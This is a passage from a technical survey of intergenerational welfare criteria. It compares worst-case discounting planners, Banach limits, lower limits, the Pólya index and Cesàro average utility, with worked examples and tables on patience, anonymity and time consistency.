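With fixed limits strictly between 0 and 1, this planner is stationary and can therefore carry out plans. But the recursion can give much lower values than the worst case over constant discount factors. For a = (1, 0, 1, 0, …), every constant δ between 0.9 and 0.99 gives a value above 0.5. The recursion gives the current date a weight of 0.01 when it is good and 0.1 when it is bad, so a is worth only 0.092. The planner would therefore prefer a steady 0.1 to a, although both experts would prefer a. The model can describe someone who strongly dislikes variation, but it is not a way to combine the opinions of people who each discount at a constant rate.

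### Plans that later planners overturn

The other rules can lead to inconsistent plans if each planner applies the same rule afresh to the dates that remain. The planner who averages the two experts equally prefers to start the project at date 28. When date 28 arrives, the best start is another 28 dates away, so the project never begins.

A worst-case planner avoids this problem if the status quo is steady. Postponing a project then multiplies its value for each expert by a positive number, so the planner rejects it at every starting date if any expert opposes it and approves it at every starting date if all experts support it. When the status quo is uneven, the planner can reverse an earlier decision. Suppose the status quo gives 5 at the first date and 0 at all later dates, and the planner considers starting the project at date 1. The project raises the worst value from 0.05 to 0.089, so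 the planner approves it. At date 1, the remaining status quo is a steady 0, and the planner cancels the project.

The problem of endless delay returns when projects have costs. In the example with a cost of 0.1, the doubled project is worth −0.01 if it starts today but 0.001 if it starts tomorrow. This can happen because the delay axiom only ensures that a good project stays good when postponed, so a bad project can become good.

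Dong-Xuan and Bich acknowledge the inconsistency and cite research on why governments are inconsistent, for example because parties alternate in power or citizens have different discount rates. This research explains the behaviour, but it is a weak defence of a rule meant to guide planners.

Millner and Heal give a better reply in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*. They give up calendar independence instead of consistency. If an averaging planner keeps the original weight for each calendar date, the impatient expert's share falls from 50 to about 6 per cent by date 28, and the project begins as planned.

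Hayashi and Lombardi object that this makes consistency trivial, since a society could choose any ranking on the first day and commit to it. They imagine a patient person and one who cares only about the present. An efficient plan gives the impatient person resources on the first day and nothing afterwards. On the second day that person still wants to consume, and Hayashi and Lombardi doubt that a planner could keep to the plan in good conscience.

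Their objection is strongest when the experts' discount factors are people's own preferences about their own lives. It has less force when the experts are advising on how to weigh different generations, because nobody is deprived when an adviser's share declines. But even then, a worst-case planner needs more than fixed weights on calendar dates. To carry out the project at date 1, the planner must take into account that date 0 had utility 5, although nothing done at date 1 can affect it. Either past utility continues to influence what later generations should do, or some plans that look best at the start will later be abandoned.

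## Equal treatment of dates without strong Pareto: Banach limits, averages and worst tails

The rules for combining experts all start from people who discount the future, so a planner who refuses to favour earlier dates needs different rules. To have a constant equivalent for every stream, this planner must give up strong Pareto, which conflicts with finite anonymity, but can keep monotonicity. Several rules remain. Many of them agree on simple streams, but they differ widely on streams whose good and bad periods keep getting longer.

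### Why single dates lose their weight

Suppose the planner averages utility under a single weighting. Finite anonymity makes c = (1, 0, 0, …) as good as a stream whose only 1 comes at date t, so every date has the same weight. That weight must be zero, since enough equal positive weights would add up to more than 1. The weighting is therefore purely finitely additive, and only the tail of a stream affects its value.

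A planner who takes the worst of several averages can satisfy finite anonymity and still respond to single dates, for example by ranking streams by their lowest entry. Swapping entries never changes the lowest one, but changing the first entry of (1, 1, 1, …) to 0 lowers the stream's value from 1 to 0. The rule is also monotone, convex, and translation and scale invariant. Dong-Xuan and Bich attribute to Rébillé's *Patience in some non-additive models* (2007) a theorem that any rule with all these properties is a minimum over purely finitely additive weightings. The lowest-entry rule is a counterexample to the theorem as they state it.

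Their own theorem uses a different condition that does exclude the lowest-entry rule. It applies equal treatment to changes instead of streams. If x + d is at least as good as x, this must remain true after finitely many entries of d trade places. Under the lowest-entry rule, adding (1, −1, 0, 0, …) to (0, 1, 1, …) gives (1, 0, 1, …), which is just as good as the original stream. Swapping the first two entries of the change and adding (−1, 1, 0, 0, …) instead gives (−1, 2, 1, …), which is worse.

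One can prove the theorem much as in the case of the delay axiom:

1. If a weighting p is supporting at x, the condition implies that p is still supporting after two dates exchange their weights.
2. Averaging over rearrangements of the first n dates gives a supporting weighting in which each of these dates has the same weight, at most 1/n.
3. As n grows, these weightings have a limit point that is also supporting at x and gives every date weight zero.

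Under scale invariance, the planner then values each stream at its minimum average over a set of purely finitely additive weightings.

### Swapping, dropping and rearranging dates

Time invariance requires a stream to be exactly as good as what remains after dropping its first date. Two streams that agree from date n onwards must then tie, because dropping n dates from each leaves the same tail. A finite rearrangement changes nothing after some date, so time invariance implies finite anonymity. Finite anonymity does not imply time invariance, even for weightings that give each single date zero weight. Under a weighting defined by a free ultrafilter, one of a = (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and a′ = (0, 1, 0, 1, …) is worth 1 and the other 0, although a′ is a without its first date.

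Strong anonymity requires indifference to every permutation of dates, including those that move infinitely many. A stream with a one at every second date must therefore tie with a stream that has a one only at every fourth date, because both have infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, and some permutation turns one into the other. Marinacci (1998), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Complete Patience and Time Invariance*, calls this condition naive patience and objects that it ignores how often good dates occur. No single weighting of dates can satisfy it, because any two infinite sets of dates that each leave out infinitely many dates would need the same weight. That weight would have to be 1/2 if we split the dates into two such sets, but 1/3 if we split them into three.

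The table shows which changes leave the value of every stream the same.

| Rule | Swapping finitely many dates | Dropping the first date | Any permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest entry | Yes | No | Yes |
| Average under a free ultrafilter | Yes | No | No |
| Banach limit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lower limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The lowest entry and the lower limit are both minima over weightings, but over different sets. If the planner considers every weighting, the minimum is the lowest entry, because all the weight can go on the worst date. If the planner considers only purely finitely additive weightings, the minimum is the lower limit. No such weighting gives less, because all but finitely many entries lie above any level below the lower limit, and a suitable free ultrafilter attains it. In one remark, Dong-Xuan and Bich mistakenly write the lower limit as a minimum over all weightings;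 for (0, 1, 1, …), that minimum is 0 but the lower limit is 1.

### Banach limits

A Banach limit is a weighting B under which dropping the first date never changes a stream's value:

B(x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = B(x₁, x₂, x₃, …).

Every Banach limit B assigns the value 1/2 to a. Dropping the first date of a leaves a′, so B(a) = B(a′). The two streams sum to the constant stream 1, so B(a) + B(a′) = 1, and each value is 1/2. A stream with a one at every fourth date has value 1/4, because it and the three streams we get by dropping its first one, two or three dates sum to the constant stream 1. In general, the value of a stream that repeats a cycle is its average over one cycle.

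For other streams, the values lie between limits that we can find by averaging over windows, meaning runs of T consecutive dates. Form a new stream whose entry at date t is the average of x over the T dates that start at t. This stream is the equal mixture of x and the streams left after dropping 1, 2, …, T − 1 dates, all of which have the same value under B. So the new stream has that value too, and B(x) is at least as high as the worst average over any T consecutive dates. This is true for every T, so

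B(x) ≥ the limit, as T grows, of the lowest average of x over any T consecutive dates.

Some Banach limit attains this bound. For each T, choose a window of length T whose average is close to the lowest, and spread the weight equally over its dates. Shifting the window by one date changes the weight of any set of dates by at most 1/T. As T grows, these weightings have a limit point, which is therefore unchanged by such shifts. The same argument with the highest averages shows that the upper bound is also attained.

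Nobody can write down a Banach limit, because the proof that one exists uses the axiom of choice or something close to it. In Solovay's model, where dependent choice replaces that axiom, there are no purely finitely additive weightings. The minimum over all Banach limits avoids this problem, since the window formula gives its value without selecting a particular Banach limit.

### Worst cases over the tail

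In the theory of repeated games, players who don't discount usually compare streams by the lower limit of their running averages, where the running average at date T is the average of all utilities up to T. Marinacci asked which axioms justify this, starting from Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem with utility streams in place of gambles. The planner then evaluates each stream by its lowest weighted average over a set of weightings, and different notions of patience give different sets.

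Strong anonymity and time invariance together lead to the lower limit. A short argument shows why:

1. Split the dates into n infinite sets and take the n streams that have ones on one set and zeros elsewhere. They are permutations of one another, so they have a common value v.
2. Their equal mixture is a steady 1/n. By convexity it is at least as good as each of them, so v is at most 1/n. Since n can be any number, v is 0.
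3. Now let x have lower limit ℓ. Infinitely many entries lie below ℓ + ε, so x is no better than some stream with ℓ + ε at infinitely many dates and a high level elsewhere. By step 2 and the invariance axioms, that stream is worth ℓ + ε.
4. All but finitely many entries lie above ℓ − ε, and by time invariance the exceptions don't matter. So x is worth at least ℓ − ε, and hence exactly ℓ.

If the planner dislikes smoothing, the result is the upper limit instead of the lower limit. Both rules are extreme. For example, a stream that gives 0 at dates 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and 1 at every other date, has a lower limit of 0, so the lower-limit rule ranks it equal to a stream of zeros.

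Marinacci's next axiom strengthens time invariance by requiring it to hold within certain mixtures. If a stream that is high on a set of dates and low elsewhere is mixed equally with the stream that swaps its high and low values, dropping dates from the first stream before mixing must leave the mixture equally good. The lower limit violates this axiom. The equal mixture of a and a′ is 1/2 at every date, so its lower limit is 1/2. But dropping the first date of a turns it into a′, so the mixture becomes a′, whose lower limit is 0.

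The axiom forces every weighting in the planner's set to be a Banach limit. The mixture of a stream with its mirror image is steady, so no weighting may give the altered mixture a lower value. Hence dropping a date can't lower the weight of the good dates under any weighting in the set. The same is true for the mirror image, so the weight can't rise either. Marinacci sees no reason to exclude any Banach limit and therefore takes the minimum over all of them, which is the worst long-window average:

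I(x) = the limit, as T grows, of the lowest average of x over any T consecutive dates.

Dong-Xuan and Bich credit Khan and Stinchcombe (2018), in *Planning for the long run*, with describing this rule as a minimum over Banach limits, but that description is already in Marinacci's proof.

Marinacci then adds a form of patience based on frequency. The natural density of a set of dates is the limit of its share of the first t dates, if the limit exists. A permutation must leave a stream equally good if, for every level, it preserves the density of the dates at or above that level. With a technical condition called regularity, this leaves only the Banach limits that agree with natural density wherever it exists. Their minimum is the Pólya index:

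I(x) is obtained by averaging x from date (1 − ε)T to date T, taking the lower limit as T grows, and then taking the limit as ε shrinks to 0.

Its windows end at T and cover a fixed share of the time since the start, however small. The worst long-window average also allows windows whose share of that time shrinks to zero.

Two streams show how much this matters. Stream h has ones everywhere except for runs of zeros, with n zeros starting at date 2ⁿ. The runs grow without limit but become so rare that the running average tends to 1. Stream g, which Marinacci uses to show that running averages need not converge, has blocks of doubling length: 2 ones, 4 zeros, 8 ones, 16 zeros, and so on. Its running average is 10/14 after the second block of ones and 10/30 after the next block of zeros, and keeps swinging between values near 2/3 and 1/3. Since g contains ever longer runs of both zeros and ones,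 Banach limits can give it any value from 0 to 1.

| Rule | a | h (rare runs of zeros) | g (doubling blocks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst long-window average | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pólya index | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower limit of running averages | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Lower limit of discounted utility as δ approaches 1 | 1/2 | 1 | about 0.497 |

The Pólya index of g is 0 because each block of zeros makes up about half of all dates so far, and a window covering a smaller share can fit inside it. Marinacci also describes the index of x as the highest long-run average of any stream that never exceeds x. A stream that never exceeds g adds nothing to its total during a block of zeros, while the block doubles the number of dates being averaged, so the average can't stay near any positive level.

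The lower limit of running averages, which Marinacci set out to explain, is also a minimum over Banach limits that agree with natural density, but over a smaller set of them. Marinacci could not find an axiom that picks out this set. The rule's value for g also depends heavily on how fast the blocks grow. If each block is ten times as long as the last, the running averages swing between 1/11 and 10/11 instead of 1/3 and 2/3.

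Discounted utility varies much less. As δ approaches 1, the value of g keeps moving, but only between about 0.497 and 0.503, because discounting gives weight to several blocks at once and has no sharp cut-off. Khan and Stinchcombe (2014), in *Patient Preferences, Intergenerational Equity and the Precautionary Principle*, show that all five rules in the table are minima over purely finitely additive weightings. For the last rule, these weightings are the limits of discount weights as δ approaches 1.

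### Banach limits alongside discount factors

The delay axiom led to geometric weights with the help of monotone continuity. Without monotone continuity, Dong-Xuan and Bich show, the rule becomes

I(x) = the minimum of p(x) + c(p) over all geometric weightings and all Banach limits p.

The fixed-point argument still gives a supporting weighting that doesn't change when we drop date 0 and rescale the rest. As under stationarity, such a weighting is geometric if date 0 has positive weight and a Banach limit if it has none. Drugeon and Ha-Huy likewise find that the same kind of axioms make near-future weights geometric and distant-future weights Banach limits.

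Suppose the planner trusts δ = 0.9 fully and puts a penalty k on every Banach limit. The plan that destroys the forest has a discounted value of 0.302 and a long-run value of 0, so it is worth the smaller of 0.302 and k. The sustainable plan is worth 0.25 whatever k is, so the planner keeps the forest if k is below 0.25. Chichilnisky's criterion also favors keeping the forest when the tail has enough weight, but it uses a fixed mixture instead of a worst case.

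Taking the worst case can give full weight to losses in the distant future, but it gives no weight to gains there. In the earlier example, a reform lowers utility to 0 for ten dates and then raises it from 0.5 to 0.6 for ever. At δ = 0.9 the reform lowers the discounted value no matter when it starts. Banach limits can't make up for this because the planner uses only the lowest value, so the planner never reforms.

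Adding time invariance rules out the geometric weightings. If the weighting for some δ had a finite penalty, a large enough loss at date 0 would lower the stream's value, but under time invariance date 0 doesn't matter. Only Banach limits remain, and the ranking determines a unique convex penalty for them. When they all have zero penalty, the criterion is the worst long-window average. If adding the same stream to both sides of a comparison also never changes the ranking, a single Banach limit remains. Dong-Xuan and Bich trace this criterion to Rébillé.

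### The long-run average

When a stream's running averages converge, their limit is its long-run average, or Cesàro average. Georg Frobenius proved in 1880 that, as δ approaches 1, discounted utility then converges to the same number. For bounded streams, John Littlewood proved the converse, that running averages converge whenever discounted utility does. Marinacci points out that a ranking meant as the limit of discounting must therefore satisfy time invariance wherever that limit exists.

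Pivato (2020), in *A Characterization of Cesàro Average Utility*, gave conditions under which preferences over sequences of outcomes maximise the long-run average of a continuous utility function. Li and Wakker (2024), in *A simple and general axiomatization of average utility maximization for infinite streams*, do without continuity by using periodic streams, which repeat a finite cycle. They impose four conditions on these streams:

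- The ranking is complete and transitive.
- Rearranging the entries within the cycle leaves a stream equally good.
- If two cycles of the same length share an entry, replacing it in both with another common entry leaves their ranking unchanged.
- An advantage that occurs often enough in the cycle outweighs any fixed disadvantage.

The cycles also measure utility. If A has utility 0, C has utility 1, and someone finds getting B at every date as good as repeating a cycle with C at seven dates and A at three, then B has utility 0.7. If no cycle matches B exactly, longer cycles can narrow down its utility as closely as we like. This is why Li and Wakker don't need continuity. They distrust it because, although no finite set of choices can refute it alone, combined with other axioms it can add restrictions that are hard to identify.

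Periodic streams then serve as a standard for evaluating other streams. For each n, repeating a stream's first n entries forever gives a periodic stream. The original stream is stable if, for any two periodic streams of different value, these repeated beginnings eventually all rank no higher than the better one or all rank no lower than the worse one. Stream g is not stable, because its repeated beginnings keep rising above a cycle that averages 0.6 and falling below one that averages 0.4. Li and Wakker exclude such streams, along with streams whose averages diverge to infinity. They also require that whenever one stream is strictly better than another, periodic streams rank between them.

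Nakamura (2026) works directly with utility levels in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*. On streams that have a long-run average, five axioms, including finite anonymity and sup-norm continuity, lead to ranking by that average.

- Uniform Pareto: a stream is strictly better if it is higher at every date by at least some fixed amount.
- One-generation additivity: adding the same number to one date of both streams leaves their ranking unchanged.
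- Mean consistency: cut both streams off at date T and continue each with its own average so far. If x is at least as good as y in this form for every late T, then x is at least as good as y.

The proof moves utility between dates, and finite anonymity and one-generation additivity together imply that such transfers make no difference. Suppose x has a higher long-run average than y. For every sufficiently late T, transfers can turn the first T entries of y into those of x, each reduced by the gap between the two averages. After T, the shortened y also stays below the shortened x by that gap, so uniform Pareto ranks the shortened x higher. Mean consistency extends this ranking to the full streams, with a small margin to keep the preference strict, and continuity handles ties.

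More familiar consistency axioms give both streams a common continuation after date T. Nakamura avoids these because a ranking that depends only on tails would tie any two streams at every T, and the axiom would make all streams equally good. Continuing each stream with its own average keeps some information about its beginning. The lower limit fails this version of the axiom. If we cut a off at any T and continue it at its average, which is 1/2 or slightly more, it beats a steady 0.4, but the full stream has a lower limit of 0 and so ranks below 0.4.

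Nakamura extends the average to all bounded streams by requiring invariance to any common stream. The resulting rules are Banach limits whose values lie between the lower and upper limits of the running averages. They can assign g any value from 1/3 to 2/3 but must assign h the value 1, whereas some other Banach limits assign it 0. A second set of axioms uses running averages only at every kth date. For bounded streams this gives the same bounds, because a few extra entries hardly change an average over many dates, although Nakamura describes the bounds as tighter.

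### The objection that no finite group counts

Li and Wakker acknowledge that fairness between infinitely many generations makes any finite number of them negligible. A million generations at 0 followed by a steady 1 are exactly as good as a steady 1 from the start. Only finitely many generations live before any given date, so a planner can excuse any temporary sacrifice at any time. The reform that raises utility to 0.6 also has the same long-run value whether it starts now or in a million dates, so at every date it is just as good to wait a little longer.

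The rules in the worst-case table and the long-run average also violate weak Pareto, because they value (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) at its limit, 0. Nakamura accepts this as the smaller loss, because completeness and continuity are useful in economic analysis and may have ethical value of their own. Under uniform Pareto, any improvement that doesn't shrink towards zero still counts. This is a good defence of ignoring gains that do shrink towards zero, but not of ignoring the million generations who each lose a full unit.

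Khan and Stinchcombe offer a better defence in their 2014 draft, which treats the infinite horizon as an approximation. Suppose society will end at a random date, and the planner divides society's expected total utility by its expected lifetime. The weight of date t is then proportional to the probability that society lasts until t. If the risk of ending is the same at every date, these are discount weights. The weights never rise from one date to the next, so their changes add up to at most the weight of date 0, which shrinks to zero as the expected lifetime grows. The limits of these weighted averages are therefore Banach limits.

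The draft applies this to a fishery, in which the fish left in the water multiply up to a natural limit. From any positive starting stock, the best long-run value is the utility of the largest catch that the stock can sustain for ever. If the stock is too small, society can stop fishing until it recovers, and the years without fish do not lower the long-run value. A much older example comes from Vauban, Louis XIV's minister, who observed that replanted French forests took almost a century to become productive and about two centuries to become fully so. Adding up costs and benefits without discounting, Vauban concluded that only the state and the church could and should undertake such projects.

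For a society that expects to last a million generations, a loss of one unit in each of the first ten lowers average utility by about 0.00001. Ignoring that loss is reasonable if the alternatives differ by more than that in the long run. But the approximation fails in the earlier case where the first million generations get 0 so that everyone afterwards can have 1.000001 instead of 1, because the later gains take about a trillion generations to make up for the loss. A planner should therefore check how long the gains take to offset the losses.

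The objection is also weaker when early decisions have permanent effects. Although the rules ignore what happens to any finite number of generations, they count the lasting effects of what those generations do. A few generations can destroy the forest, which lowers the long-run value from 0.25 to 0.

Li and Wakker's approach suggests restricting the streams instead. No two periodic streams differ at only finitely many dates, and on these streams the average satisfies even strong Pareto. Weak Pareto also holds on Li and Wakker's larger domains if any two different utility levels are at least some fixed distance apart. But a planner deciding about a single famine or war needs to compare streams that differ at only finitely many dates.

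For those comparisons, running totals can break ties between streams with the same average. Every generation then counts again, but streams such as (0, 1, 1, …) no longer have constant equivalents, just as they have none under the overtaking criterion.
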